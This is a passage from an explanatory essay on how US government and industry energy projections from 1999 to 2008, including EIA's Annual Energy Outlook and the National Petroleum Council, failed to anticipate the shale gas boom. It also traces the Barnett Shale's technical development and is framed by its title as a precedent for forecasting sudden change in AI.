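# The US shale gas and tight oil boom as an outcome outside forecasters' ranges, and as a precedent for AI

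## How US energy projections and their ranges are made

The US shale boom was a rapid rise in natural gas production that began in the mid-2000s and spread to crude oil a few years later. Companies combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, in which crews pump fluid and sand into rock at high pressure to open cracks and hold them open. This made it profitable to produce gas and oil from shale and similar rock. In the mid-2000s, government and industry forecasters had projected growing imports of both fuels. Instead, the United States became the world's largest producer of both, and a net exporter of natural gas and of petroleum as a whole.

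The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, publishes long-term projections in its *Annual Energy Outlook* (AEO). In the central projection of the 2005 edition (AEO2005), US production in 2025 was 21.8 trillion cubic feet (Tcf) of gas and 4.7 million barrels a day of crude oil. Actual production in 2025 was 39 Tcf and 13.6 million barrels a day, according to EIA's *The United States set record energy production in 2025, again* (2026). EIA had also projected net imports of 6.4 Tcf of liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled into a liquid so that ships can carry it. Instead, the US exported 5.5 Tcf of LNG in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Natural Gas Imports and Exports Monthly* (2026).

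The central projection was plainly wrong. Whether the outcome also fell outside the forecasters' ranges depends on how EIA produces those ranges and what they cover. The answer affects how useful the boom is as a precedent for sudden change in other technologies, including AI.

### EIA and the Annual Energy Outlook

EIA is part of the Department of Energy, but by law no other government official has to approve its data, analyses or forecasts. The AEO is therefore the agency's own work, not a statement of the administration's policy. EIA publishes it because the Department of Energy Organization Act of 1977 requires the agency's head to report annually on trends and projections in energy use and supply.

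Federal, state and local governments, trade associations and planners in private companies use the projections. Much of what they plan takes years to build and decades to pay off. A company considering an LNG import terminal in 2005, for example, needed to estimate how much gas the country would produce in 2025.

### The model behind the projections

Since the 1994 edition, EIA has produced the AEO with the National Energy Modeling System (NEMS), a computer model of US energy markets. The basic design goes back to the National Research Council's *The National Energy Modeling System* (1992), which proposed separate modules that run one after another under a control program until their results agree. EIA's *The National Energy Modeling System* (2023) describes the same arrangement in its current form. In outline, a run works like this:

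1. Analysts enter the assumptions, including a path for the world oil price, a rate of economic growth, current laws, and the size and cost of energy resources.
2. Four supply modules (oil and gas production, the natural gas market, coal, and renewables) calculate how much energy producers would offer at a given set of prices.
3. Two conversion modules calculate how power plants and refineries would turn fuels into electricity, gasoline and other products.
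4. Four demand modules (homes, commercial buildings, industry and transport) calculate how much energy users would buy at those prices.
5. An integrating module compares supply with demand. If they differ, the modules run again with new prices until the two sides match. The model produces one such solution for each year of the projection.

Further modules link energy to the wider economy, to world oil markets and to carbon dioxide emissions. For natural gas, a much simplified version of the calculation is to find the price *p* at which

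D(*p*) = S(*p*) + M(*p*),

where D is consumption, S is domestic production and M is net imports. If domestic production is low at every plausible price, imports have to fill the gap. That is roughly what happened in AEO2005, where consumption reached almost 31 Tcf in 2025 and production only 21.8.

The model takes the oil price path and the rate of economic growth as inputs. EIA prepares the price path in a separate analysis each year and buys its economic projections from an outside vendor. Feedback inside the model can adjust both, but usually not by much. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022), which compares past projections with what happened, names these two inputs as main contributors to the errors. AEO2005 had the economy growing by 3.1% a year and the oil price falling from $35 a barrel in 2004 to $25 in 2010, then rising to about $30 in 2025 (in 2003 dollars).

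For shale, some less conspicuous inputs matter at least as much. The oil and gas module calculates production from prices, but analysts have to enter how much gas and oil the ground holds, how much each new well adds to reserves (the "finding rate"), what wells cost and how quickly their output declines. The model can therefore produce a shale boom only if the resources and costs they enter allow one. Changes in these inputs directly affect the results. AEO2005 projected a 2025 gas price more than 30 cents per thousand cubic feet higher than the previous year's edition did, mainly because analysts had lowered the assumed finding rates for onshore gas.

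### Reference case, side cases and ranges

The Reference case is the AEO's central projection, in which EIA assumes that laws stay as they are and that existing trends in technology, population and markets continue. For AEO2005, EIA used the laws and regulations in force at the end of October 2004. A side case is another run of the model in which EIA changes one or a few assumptions. The range for a variable in a given year is the span between its lowest and highest values across the published cases.

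A side case in AEO2005 shows what such a range measures. By October 2004 crude oil cost about $46 a barrel, well above the Reference case path, so EIA ran a case that started from futures prices and reached $35 in 2025. EIA's *Long-Run Energy Outlook Examines Impact of Alternative Crude Oil Price Trends* (2004) reports that, with the higher price, projected US oil production in 2025 was 0.5 million barrels a day higher than in the Reference case and consumption was 0.6 million lower. Net imports supplied 66% of US petroleum demand instead of 68%.

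Those two cases give a range of 66% to 68%. The two-point difference measures how strongly the model's import share responds to one moderate change in the oil price, not how uncertain the import share was. EIA reports that the United States was a net exporter of petroleum in 2025, so the actual share was below zero. The full edition of AEO2005 also included cases with higher and lower oil prices.

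EIA also ran two side cases on oil and gas technology. In the rapid technology case, analysts raised by 50% the parameters for the effect of technical progress on finding rates, drilling costs, operating costs and the share of wells that succeed. In the slow technology case, they cut them by 50%. The spread is narrower than it sounds because the change applies to the pace of improvement and not to the amount of oil and gas. If drilling costs fell by 2% a year in the Reference case, for example, a 50% faster pace would be 3% a year, and after 20 years costs would be less than a fifth below the Reference case level.

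EIA has since changed its set of cases, and the *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (AEO2026) has ten side cases. In the High Oil and Gas Supply case, each shale or tight oil well yields 50% more over its lifetime than in the central case. The economy grows by 2.2% a year in the high economic growth case, 1.2% in the low one and 1.7% in the central case.

EIA bases its side cases on the assumptions that are most uncertain and most affect the results. It does not run every combination of these assumptions, so a future with both expensive oil and fast technical progress lies inside the published range only if some other case gives a number at least as extreme. As of 2022, EIA published many side cases in even years and fewer in odd years, so a range could narrow from one edition to the next even if forecasters had not become more confident.

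### Projections and forecasts

An AEO projection gives the level production will reach if laws stay the same, oil follows a given price path and technology improves at a given pace. A probabilistic forecast might instead give a 90% chance that production in 2025 will fall between two stated numbers, without making that conditional on such assumptions. If a forecaster issues many 90% intervals, readers can check whether about nine in ten contain the outcome. They can't check AEO ranges this way because EIA attaches no probability to them.

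EIA has not always distinguished projections from forecasts. The preface to AEO2005 described its projections as "not statements of what will happen" but of what might happen under the assumptions used. The next sentence called them "business-as-usual trend forecasts", and the main results appeared under the title "Reference Case Forecast". More recent wording is more cautious. The 2022 retrospective describes the projections as what the agency believes "would" happen given its assumptions, while the *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) uses "could". In AEO2026, the agency renamed the Reference case the Counterfactual Baseline and told readers not to regard it as the most likely case.

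EIA does make near-term forecasts, and calls them forecasts. For example, its *U.S. natural gas production to reach record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026) gives a forecast for each of the two years.

The Reference case's conditional wording excuses a miss caused by a new law more easily than it excuses the shale miss. If Congress passes a new energy law and consumption falls, the Reference case has not really failed, because one of its stated conditions no longer holds. But the miss on shale production came mostly from technology, and EIA had to estimate how fast technology would improve. EIA's 2025 retrospective attributes the growth in gas production mainly to longer horizontal wells, better fracturing and higher recovery rates, and the growth in oil production to similar techniques. A change in the law did matter for oil exports, which grew faster after the repeal of export restrictions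 in late 2015. EIA had warned about technology in general terms. The preface to AEO2005 lists technological breakthroughs, along with severe weather, strikes and political disruptions, as random events that nobody can anticipate.

A planner who needs a single number for 2025 will probably use the Reference case, whether or not it carries a disclaimer. So it is fair to ask how accurate these projections have been, as long as the test does not treat them as promises.

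EIA has moved towards probabilities by studying its past errors. For the 2022 retrospective, it grouped Reference case errors by how far ahead each projection looked, from 0 to 15 years, and calculated the standard deviation of each group, following a method that Lynn Kaack, Jay Apt, Granger Morgan and Patrick McSharry published in 2017. A user can then draw an error band around a new projection. If errors ten years ahead had a standard deviation of 20%, for example, a projection of 30 Tcf would have a band of about 24 to 36 Tcf. The outcome should fall inside the band about two times in three if the errors centre on zero, follow a bell curve and continue to behave as they did in the past, though a new technology can change how they behave.

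### Rock, reserves and units

In a conventional field, oil or gas has moved through porous rock and collected beneath a layer that traps it. The pores are connected enough for the fuel to flow to a well. In tight rock they connect so poorly that little flows until crews fracture the rock. Shale gas is natural gas from shale, one kind of tight rock. Tight oil is crude oil from shale and similar rock, and companies produce it by the same methods. Older EIA publications often use the broader term "unconventional gas", which also includes gas from tight sandstone and coal seams, so figures for unconventional gas cover more than shale gas. Oil wells also produce some gas, so an oil boom can raise gas production even when gas prices are low.

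Two measures of what is in the ground are easy to confuse:

- **Proved reserves** are the quantities that companies can recover with reasonable certainty from known fields, at current prices and with current methods.
- **Technically recoverable resources** are the quantities that current technology could extract, whatever the cost. They include estimates for fields that nobody has yet discovered, and they are usually much larger.

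Better drilling technology can raise both figures even though the rock has not changed, so a 2005 resource estimate depends partly on what drillers could do in 2005.

Gas production is also reported in two ways. Marketed gas still contains heavier hydrocarbons such as ethane and propane, and dry gas is what remains after processing plants remove these as liquids. Marketed production averaged 118.5 billion cubic feet a day (Bcf/d) in 2025, according to EIA, or about 43 Tcf over the year. The liquids accounted for about 4 Tcf, which leaves the 39 Tcf of dry gas. The AEO2005 projection of 21.8 Tcf was also for dry gas, so comparing it with the marketed figure would overstate the miss by about 4 Tcf.

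Annual and daily figures convert as follows, for a year of 365 days:

| From | To | Multiply by | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bcf/d | Tcf a year | 0.365 | 10 Bcf/d = 3.65 Tcf a year |
| Tcf a year | Bcf/d | 2.74 | 39 Tcf a year = 107 Bcf/d |
| Million barrels a day | Million barrels a year | 365 | 13.6 million a day = 4,964 million a year |
| Million barrels a year | Million barrels a day | 0.00274 | 1,000 million a year = 2.74 million a day |

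Net imports are imports minus exports, so a negative figure means that the country is a net exporter. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the United States imported 3,247.5 billion cubic feet of natural gas in 2025 and exported 8,973.2 billion. Its net imports were therefore about −5.7 trillion cubic feet (Tcf).

Percentage errors for net imports can make a miss look larger than it was. Across the editions from 1994 to 2022, EIA found that Reference case projections missed by an average of 11.3% for dry gas production, 8.9% for gas consumption and 284.9% for net gas imports. Much of the difference arises because net imports are small relative to production and consumption, so a modest miss in either can be a large percentage of net imports. Suppose a country expects to consume 30 trillion cubic feet (Tcf) and produce 27, and so to import 3. If production turns out 10% higher, at 29.7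 Tcf, and consumption does not change, net imports are only 0.3 Tcf and the projection was ten times the actual figure. A miss in Tcf or barrels a day gives a fairer idea of how large the surprise was.

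## 1999 to 2008: from expected cheap gas to expected import dependence

Between 1999 and 2008, EIA changed its view of the US gas market twice. Until about 2003, it projected that Americans would use much more gas at low prices and that domestic wells would supply most of the increase. It then lowered its production projections and expected imported LNG to fill the gap. Its projections relied most heavily on LNG in AEO2005. From AEO2006, it lowered its import projections too, without raising those for production, because it now expected high prices to hold back consumption.

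The changes are easiest to follow for a single year. These are the Reference case projections for 2020, in Tcf, from the 2022 retrospective by EIA:

| Edition | Consumption | Dry gas production | Net imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEO1999 | 32.3 | 27.4 | 5.0 |
| AEO2000 | 31.5 | 26.4 | 5.1 |
| AEO2001 | 34.7 | 29.0 | 5.8 |
| AEO2002 | 33.8 | 28.5 | 5.5 |
| AEO2003 | 32.1 | 25.1 | 6.7 |
| AEO2004 | 30.4 | 23.8 | 6.5 |
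| AEO2005 | 30.0 | 21.9 | 7.9 |
| AEO2006 | 26.9 | 21.4 | 5.0 |
| AEO2007 | 26.3 | 20.8 | 5.4 |
| AEO2008 | 23.3 | 19.7 | 3.6 |
| Actual | 30.5 | 33.5 | −2.7 |

Between AEO2001 and AEO2008, EIA lowered its projection of 2020 gas production by nearly a third. Actual production was higher than EIA projected in any of the ten editions, so the error grew from 13% to 41%. EIA projected consumption more accurately. AEO2005 was within 2% of the actual figure, so its large error on imports came almost entirely from its production projection.

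EIA made these revisions because old fields were producing less and extra drilling had disappointing results. But most of this evidence concerned conventional gas.

### Cheap and plentiful gas

The optimism peaked in EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2001* (2000). EIA projected that gas consumption would rise from 21.4 Tcf in 1999 to 34.7 Tcf in 2020, or 2.3% a year. Power companies would account for much of the growth, since gas-fired plants needed less capital than coal-fired ones. Gas would generate 36% of the country's electricity in 2020, up from 16%. The wellhead price (the price producers receive at the well) would be $3.13 per thousand cubic feet in 2020, in 1999 dollars, slightly below the roughly $3.30 EIA expected for 2000.

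Some of this growth reflected assumptions about the economy rather than about gas. EIA raised its assumption for US economic growth from 2.1% a year in AEO2000 to 3.0% in the next edition, partly because the government had changed how it measured national income. A larger economy would use more electricity, which was a major reason why projected gas consumption in 2020 rose by 3.2 Tcf between the two editions.

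Domestic production would reach 29.0 Tcf. Net imports would supply another 5.8 Tcf, mostly by pipeline from Canada, and LNG would contribute only 0.7 Tcf. Two of the country's four LNG import terminals, at Cove Point in Maryland and Elba Island in Georgia, had stood idle for years.

Of the ten editions, AEO2001 came closest to actual gas production in 2020, but EIA had not anticipated where the gas would come from. EIA put technically recoverable gas at 1,281 Tcf and assumed that technology would keep improving at its historical rate. It listed horizontal drilling and fracturing among the industry's advances, but described them separately and mentioned fracturing as a way to stimulate wells whose output had declined. It expected growth in unconventional gas to come mainly from tight sandstone and coal seams in the Rocky Mountains.

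The agency also tested how much its resource estimate affected projected production. In a high resource case, it raised its estimates of unproved conventional gas by 20% and of unproved unconventional gas by 40%. Projected production in 2020 rose by only 1.3 Tcf, to 30.3 Tcf, because the model limited how fast the number of rigs and wells could grow. When EIA cut resources by the same percentages, projected production fell by 4.4 Tcf. Even the high resource case was about 3 Tcf below actual production. EIA did warn readers not to treat the two resource estimates as upper and lower bounds.

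### The price spike and the weak response to drilling

By the time AEO2001 appeared in December 2000, the spot price of gas was more than $5 per thousand cubic feet. Low prices in 1998 had discouraged drilling, and by April 1999 only 371 rigs were drilling for gas. New gas-fired power plants then added to demand while stocks in storage were low. Higher prices had brought the number of rigs back up to 840 by November 2000. EIA expected the new wells to add significantly to supply after 6 to 18 months and prices to fall.

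The winter turned out colder than normal. Phyllis Martin, an EIA analyst who worked on the gas projections, reported in the Oil & Gas Journal article *EIA: LNG will supply more than 20% of US gas by 2025* (2005) that the average wellhead price was $3.68 in 2000, almost $1.50 more than the year before. It stayed above $3.50 in every later year except 2002, and in 2004 it was close to $5.50.

Drilling increased as EIA had expected, but production rose only from 19.2 Tcf in 2000 to 19.6 Tcf in 2001, then fell to 18.9 Tcf in 2002 and 18.1 Tcf in 2005. Hurricanes Katrina and Rita reduced production in 2005, but it had already been falling.

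EIA took some time to change its long-term view. AEO2002, the first edition after that winter, raised the projected price for 2020 by only six cents, to $3.26, and lowered projected consumption by 1 Tcf. AEO2003, a year later, made the large cut in projected production.

By the middle of the decade, the agency could also see that its earlier projections had been too high. AEO1999 projected 2005 production of 21.6 Tcf and AEO2001 projected 20.8 Tcf, 19% and 15% above the actual figure. Anyone correcting for recent errors would have lowered the projections for later years too.

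### The National Petroleum Council's 2003 study

The National Petroleum Council's *Balancing Natural Gas Policy* (2003) gave the oil and gas industry's detailed explanation of the disappointing output. The Council is a federal committee that advises the Secretary of Energy, and its members come largely from the industry. Spencer Abraham, then Secretary, had asked it to study gas supply and demand up to 2025. More than 100 people from producers, service companies, consultancies and government agencies worked on the supply side alone.

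They examined ten years of production data from wells in each major producing area. Better technology kept the initial output of new wells about the same as before, but that output declined faster and the wells yielded less gas in total. Without new drilling, US production would fall by 25% to 30% a year. With annual production at about 19 Tcf, companies had to replace about 5 to 6 Tcf every year to keep output level.

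The drilling boom of 2000 and 2001 seemed to confirm the problem. The number of active rigs doubled, but production in the lower 48 states rose by less than 5%, and it fell back quickly when companies stopped the extra drilling. Companies drilled most of the additional wells where they could expect low yields, because few better sites remained.

The Council concluded that conventional production would inevitably decline and that total production would depend on unconventional gas. Because unconventional wells produced slowly, it thought the industry would struggle to keep output level even at high prices. It expected that North America would no longer meet its growing needs. It also expected traditional producing areas to supply about 75% of US demand in the long term, with LNG and Arctic gas providing most of the rest.

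This was good evidence about old fields but weaker evidence about total production, because the Council's calculation of declining yields per well left out unconventional gas and gas from the deep waters of the Gulf of Mexico. The Council separately judged that unconventional gas would do little more than offset the decline, based on how unconventional wells performed at the time. It attributed 14% of production in 2025 to future advances in technology, but chose not to model any "ground-breaking new technology" because it did not consider it likely.

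The Council set out two scenarios, which differed mainly in government policy:

- In **Reactive Path**, governments continue to encourage the use of gas while restricting drilling on much federal land and offshore. High prices still lead to some new supply, including a pipeline from Alaska and seven new LNG terminals in North America.
- In **Balanced Future**, governments open more areas to drilling, approve LNG terminals faster and make it easier for factories and power plants to switch fuels. Companies build nine new terminals, and gas is cheaper.

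The Council claimed that the policies in Balanced Future could save $1 trillion in gas costs over 20 years. Oil & Gas Journal's *New NPC natural gas report receives praise, criticism* reported that producers' groups praised the study, while consumer groups and environmentalists wanted more emphasis on efficiency and conservation. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *A Gas Crisis, or Not?* put the claimed annual saving at about 40% of what the country then spent on gas each year, and argued that the Council's conclusions raised more questions than they answered.

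EIA's *Natural Gas Markets* compared both scenarios with the AEO2004 Reference case. The table shows the main figures for 2025. The last two rows give the unproved resources assumed in each projection.

| | AEO2004 | Reactive Path | Balanced Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption (Tcf) | 31.4 | 27.6 | 26.6 |
| Production (Tcf) | 24.0 | 20.9 | 20.8 |
| Unconventional production, lower 48 (Tcf) | 9.2 | 7.9 | 7.3 |
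| Net imports (Tcf) | 7.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Net LNG imports (Tcf) | 4.8 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Price (2002 dollars per million Btu) | 4.28 | 5 to 7 | 3 to 5 |
| Unproved resources, lower 48 (Tcf) | 1,065 | 770 | 874 |
| Unconventional part of these (Tcf) | 475 | 216 | 234 |

A million British thermal units (Btu) is roughly the heat content of a thousand cubic feet of gas. The AEO2004 price is for gas at the well, while the Council's prices are for gas at Henry Hub, a pipeline junction in Louisiana, so the two are not exactly comparable.

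The industry was more pessimistic than the government. The Council assumed less than half as much unconventional gas as EIA did, and higher gas production costs in the lower 48 states. It also projected much slower growth in manufacturing, which accounts for most of the difference between the two consumption projections.

Production in the Council's two scenarios differs by only 0.1 Tcf, even though opening more land to drilling increased the available resource by more than 100 Tcf. Lower prices presumably made drilling less attractive elsewhere. The Council designed the scenarios to compare policies and told readers not to treat them as forecasts. A planner who used them as a production range anyway would have expected about 18 Tcf less than was actually produced in 2025.

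### LNG in AEO2004 and AEO2005

EIA had moved in the same direction by the end of 2003. Oil & Gas Journal's *EIA annual outlook sees higher natural gas prices* (2003) reported that AEO2004 projected 3.5 Tcf less gas consumption and 2.8 Tcf less production in 2025 than AEO2003 had. Projected LNG imports for 2025 more than doubled, to 4.8 Tcf.

A year later, in AEO2005, the agency raised LNG imports again. The Reference case for 2025 looked like this:

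| | 2003 | 2025 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Gas consumption (Tcf) | 22.4 | 30.7 |
| Dry gas production (Tcf) | 19.0 | 21.8 |
| Net gas imports (Tcf) | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| LNG imports (Tcf) | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| Wellhead price (2003 dollars per thousand cubic feet) | $4.98 | $4.79 |
| Wellhead price (dollars of each year) | $4.98 | $8.23 |
| Net imports as a share of petroleum demand | 56% | 68% |

The two prices for 2025 come from the same projection. Martin gave $8.23 in the Oil & Gas Journal without saying which year's dollars she meant, while EIA gave $4.79 in 2003 dollars when it released the projections. Inflation of about 2.5% a year would raise $4.79 to $8.23 by 2025, so the higher figure is almost certainly a nominal price. In real terms, EIA expected gas to cost slightly less in 2025 than in 2003.

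Even the small projected increase in production depended heavily on Alaska. EIA assumed that a pipeline from the state would open in 2016 and add 1.8 Tcf a year by 2025. Unconventional gas would add 2 Tcf. EIA projected that total production would rise by only 2.8 Tcf, so output from other sources would have to fall by about 1 Tcf. Imports from Canada would also decline, because Canada's old fields were running down while its demand grew.

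LNG could fill the gap because it had become cheaper to produce and ship. By about 2000, many developers thought they could sell it profitably in the United States at $3.50 per thousand cubic feet, and the market price was now well above that. Imports could therefore expand whenever domestic gas became expensive, which helped keep the projected price down. LNG was projected to supply 21% of US gas in 2025, or between 17% and 24% in the side cases with faster and slower technical progress. Martin called this a major departure from the forecasts of five years earlier, when EIA and others expected LNG to remain a minor source.

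### Investment in power plants and LNG terminals

Companies had already invested heavily on the expectation of cheap gas. In a 1999 study, the National Petroleum Council assumed that they would build 144 gigawatts of new gas-fired power plants by 2015. In 2003, it expected them to complete more than 200 gigawatts by 2005. Many of these plants could burn only gas, so their owners could not easily switch fuels when gas became expensive.

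Companies then rushed to propose LNG import terminals because they expected gas to be scarce. By March 2005, according to Martin, they had proposed more than 50 in the United States, Canada and Mexico. At peak rates, these terminals could have imported almost 26 Tcf a year, nearly as much gas as the three countries had consumed in 2003. The US proposals accounted for 16 Tcf of that capacity.

Public officials also wanted more LNG. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told a Senate committee that the country could not encourage the use of gas while being conflicted about importing more LNG. Congress extended the law on deepwater ports to offshore gas terminals and set a timetable for permit decisions. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates onshore terminals, ruled that the owners of two new terminals did not have to open them to other companies, which made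 it easier for one company to invest in the whole chain from gas field to customer.

The Council estimated that each Bcf/d of capacity in that chain cost $5 billion to $10 billion, including the foreign gas field, the liquefaction plant, the ships and the import terminal. It projected total LNG spending to 2025 at more than $90 billion in Reactive Path and nearly $115 billion in Balanced Future. A terminal would take more than five years from the first permit application to the first imports, so developers had to commit long before they knew what the price of gas would be when the terminal opened.

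Companies had committed less money than the number of proposals suggests, since a proposal costs far less than a terminal. Martin thought it highly unlikely that all the proposals would go ahead. In AEO2005, EIA projected 4.8 Tcf a year of capacity at new terminals in the United States and the Bahamas by 2025, less than a third of what companies had proposed for the United States alone.

Some projects did go ahead. The owners of Cove Point and Elba Island had reopened their terminals by the end of 2003. In March 2005, Excelerate Energy received the first cargo at Energy Bridge, a terminal off the Gulf Coast that was the first new one in the US in more than 20 years. EIA reported in AEO2006 that Cheniere Energy was building two more by August 2005, at Freeport in Texas and in Cameron Parish, Louisiana, and assumed that they would open in 2008 and 2009. Their combined capacity was 4.1 Bcf/d,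 or about 1.5 Tcf a year, slightly more than all US terminals had in 2004. The owners of several import terminals later converted them to export gas.

### AEO2006 to AEO2008: high prices and flat production

EIA changed its outlook again in *Annual Energy Outlook 2006 with Projections to 2030*, this time mainly because of oil. It decided it had underestimated how tight the world oil market would remain, and raised its projected oil price for 2025 from about $33 to $54 a barrel (in 2004 dollars). EIA expected expensive oil to lead other countries to use more gas, which would raise the price of LNG and leave less of it for the United States. It therefore cut its projection of LNG imports in 2025 from 6.4 to 4.1 Tcf.

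It also cut its projection of gas consumption in 2025 from 30.7 to 27.0 Tcf, mostly because of higher gas prices. The expected boom in gas-fired electricity largely disappeared from the forecast. Power companies were now projected to add 154 gigawatts of coal-fired and 130 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity between 2004 and 2030.

Despite the higher prices, EIA lowered its projection of 2025 gas production slightly from the AEO2005 figure, to 21.2 Tcf, because it expected less gas from offshore fields. Companies had discovered fewer reserves in 2004 than EIA had anticipated, and the hurricanes of 2005 had delayed offshore drilling. EIA expected unconventional gas to become the largest domestic source, but to grow by only 2 Tcf between 2004 and 2030, to 9.5 Tcf.

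EIA was much less certain about LNG. Across the AEO2006 cases on gas prices, LNG supply and technology, net LNG imports in 2030 ranged from 1.3 to 9.6 Tcf. Someone planning an import terminal could see from this range that it might go partly unused. But in every case the United States was a net importer of LNG, and it later became a large exporter.

The oil forecasts were simpler, because EIA had never expected domestic production to grow for long. AEO2001 projected that crude oil production would decline to 5.1 million barrels a day by 2020. AEO2005 projected a peak of 6.2 million in 2009 and a fall to 4.7 million in 2025. AEO2006 projected a peak of 5.9 million in 2014, despite the much higher oil price, and a fall to 4.6 million by 2030. The projected share of petroleum demand met by net imports in 2025 fell from 70% in AEO2004 to 68% in AEO2005 and 60% in AEO2006. The reduction in AEO2006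 came from lower consumption and more domestic supply of all liquid fuels, with no visible contribution from tight oil.

EIA's gas projections continued to fall. AEO2008 projected that consumption would hardly grow, starting at 22.9 Tcf in 2007, never exceeding 23.8 Tcf and returning to 23.3 Tcf in 2021. Projected net imports for 2020 were less than half the AEO2005 figure, but only because EIA had cut its consumption projection by 6.6 Tcf, while also cutting production by 2.2 Tcf. AEO2008 projected that shale gas would supply only about 2.2 Tcf in 2030.

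The International Energy Agency, which advises industrialised countries on energy, took a similar view in its *World Energy Outlook 2008*. In its reference scenario, US gas production shrank by an average of 0.1% a year between 2006 and 2030. That rate would take production from 18.5 Tcf in 2006 to about 18 Tcf in 2030. The agency did not give separate figures for shale gas.

So the US government, the American industry and an international agency all expected production to stay roughly level or grow slowly. Their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would have been, because they were looking at the same declining fields and the same weak response to drilling, and EIA staff had taken part in the Council's work on pipelines. EIA and the Council made separate and widely different estimates of how much gas remained, but neither estimate led to a projection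 of rapid growth.

By then, companies had been working in the Barnett Shale in Texas for more than two decades. US gas production rose to 20.2 Tcf in 2008, more than EIA had projected in that year's edition for any year up to 2021.

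## 1981 to 2008: how shale gas became profitable

Companies first made shale gas profitable on a large scale in the Barnett Shale, a layer of rock more than a mile underground near Fort Worth, Texas. Mitchell Energy, a gas producer, first tested the layer in 1981. By 1997 the company had spent about $250 million there, more than it had earned from the gas. It then found a much cheaper way to fracture the rock. Devon Energy bought Mitchell in January 2002 and combined the cheaper method with horizontal wells, and other producers soon did the same.

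Much of this history comes from Dan Steward, a geologist who worked on the Barnett at Mitchell Energy from 1981 to 2001. He summarised it in *George P. Mitchell and the Barnett Shale*, published in the Journal of Petroleum Technology. The main academic account, *A Retrospective Review of Shale Gas Development in the United States* by the economists Wang and Krupnick (2013), relies heavily on a book that Steward published in 2007, so the two accounts are not independent.

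### How gas gets out of shale

Gas flows into a well because the pressure in the rock is higher than the pressure in the well. For a vertical well with a steady flow, a simplified version of the relationship is

*q* = *C* × *k* × *h* × (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / *μ*,

where *q* is the flow, *k* is the permeability of the rock (how easily fluids pass through it), *h* is the thickness of the layer, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the pressures in the rock and in the well, and *μ* is the viscosity of the gas. *C* depends on the width of the well and the area it drains.

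Shale has a very low permeability, *k*. In *Development of the Barnett Shale Play, Fort Worth Basin* (2007), the geologist Kent Bowker gives the permeability of the Barnett in nanodarcies, or billionths of a darcy, the standard unit. If a well in sandstone with a permeability of one thousandth of a darcy produces 5 million cubic feet of gas a day, the same well in shale with a permeability of 100 nanodarcies would produce 500 cubic feet a day, worth about a dollar at late-1990s prices.

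Drillers can't make the shale itself more permeable, so they use hydraulic fracturing to shorten the distance that gas has to seep through it. After fracturing, the gas only has to reach the nearest crack. The more rock surface the cracks expose, the more gas escapes.

The fluid affects both the cost of fracturing and the shape of the cracks. From the mid-1980s to 1997, Mitchell Energy used water thickened with gel, because gel can carry a lot of sand. Plain water carries very little, and most engineers thought a well needed as much sand as the company could afford. But Bowker explains that in rock as tight as the Barnett, even a crack with hardly any sand conducts gas far better than the shale around it. Water is also thinner, so it gets into small fissures that gel can't enter and opens a wider network of cracks.

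Horizontal drilling exposes more of the shale to the well. The lower part of the Barnett, which holds most of the gas, averages 300 feet thick, and a vertical well passes straight down through it. A horizontal well turns and runs sideways through the shale, often for thousands of feet. According to *How the Shale Revolution is Shaping the Future* (Bui, 2026), this increases the area through which gas can enter the well by 20 to 30 times.

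A single fracturing job can't treat the whole length of a horizontal well effectively, so crews work in stages. They seal off one section, fracture it, and move on to the next. A well with ten stages is roughly like ten fractured wells that share one vertical shaft.

Two kinds of seismic imaging help companies decide where to drill and how to fracture. In a 3-D seismic survey, a crew sends sound waves into the ground and maps the rock layers and faults from the echoes. In microseismic mapping, sensors in a nearby well pick up the small tremors that fracturing causes, and engineers use them to work out how far and in which direction the cracks have spread. Tracking the cracks was important in the Barnett because much of it lies close to the Ellenburger, a formation full of water, and cracks that reach the Ellenburger let water into the well.

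### Mitchell Energy's early wells, 1981 to 1996

In 1981 Mitchell Energy was the largest gas producer in North Texas, but it expected its shallower fields there to run down within about ten years. It needed gas for its processing plant and pipeline network, and to fulfill a long-term contract with the Natural Gas Pipeline Company of America. The contract price was well above the market price. Steward recalled that the difference was $1.25 per thousand cubic feet, and said the company could not have developed the Barnett without that money.

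The first test of the Barnett shale was partly an accident. George Mitchell, who controlled Mitchell Energy, had a well called C.W. Slay No. 1 deepened to look for gas in the limestone below the shale. The limestone was too tight, so he asked for a test of the shale instead. A crew fractured the shale in September 1981, and the well produced about 250,000 cubic feet a day, too little for the pipeline company to pay for a connection. Mitchell Energy paid for the connection itself and began selling the gas in June 1982, which probably explains why Steward (2007), in *The Barnett Shale Play*, dates the first test to 1982.

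The company kept its risks low by deepening wells it was drilling anyway for shallower gas. It deepened 41 wells by the end of 1986 and produced Barnett gas from about half of them, but in 1987 it considered only one of these a commercial success. Its engineers first fractured the shale with foam, which companies used in the Appalachian shales, then switched to gel and made the fractures longer. New wells, with fractures designed to reach 1,500 feet on each side, often started out producing 0.9 to 1.1 million cubic feet a day. By 1989 the company expected such a well to produce about 1 billion cubic feet (Bcf) over 25 years.

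That was enough for Mitchell Energy to continue, but not enough to attract many competitors. By 1995 it had completed 264 Barnett wells, while eight other companies had completed 20 between them. Between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s, the engineers gradually cut the time to drill a well from about 20 days to 11 and the cost of drilling by about 15%. Cheaper sand and other small changes later cut the cost of fracturing by 10%.

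Other experiments failed. In 1991 the company drilled its first horizontal well in the Barnett with help from the Gas Research Institute (GRI), which the gas industry had set up to fund research. The crew fractured it only once, with gel, and the well wasn't profitable. GRI concluded that vertical wells made more economic sense in the Barnett, according to the industry magazine GEO ExPro. Bui dates the successful use of horizontal drilling there to the 1980s, but well records show that it came more than a decade later.

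In 1995 the pipeline company paid to end the contract. Mitchell Energy then had to sell its gas at market prices, which were about a dollar per thousand cubic feet below the contract price, and new Barnett wells barely broke even. Mitchell kept drilling partly because it would otherwise have had idle rigs and too little gas for its processing plant.

### The switch to water, 1997 to 2001

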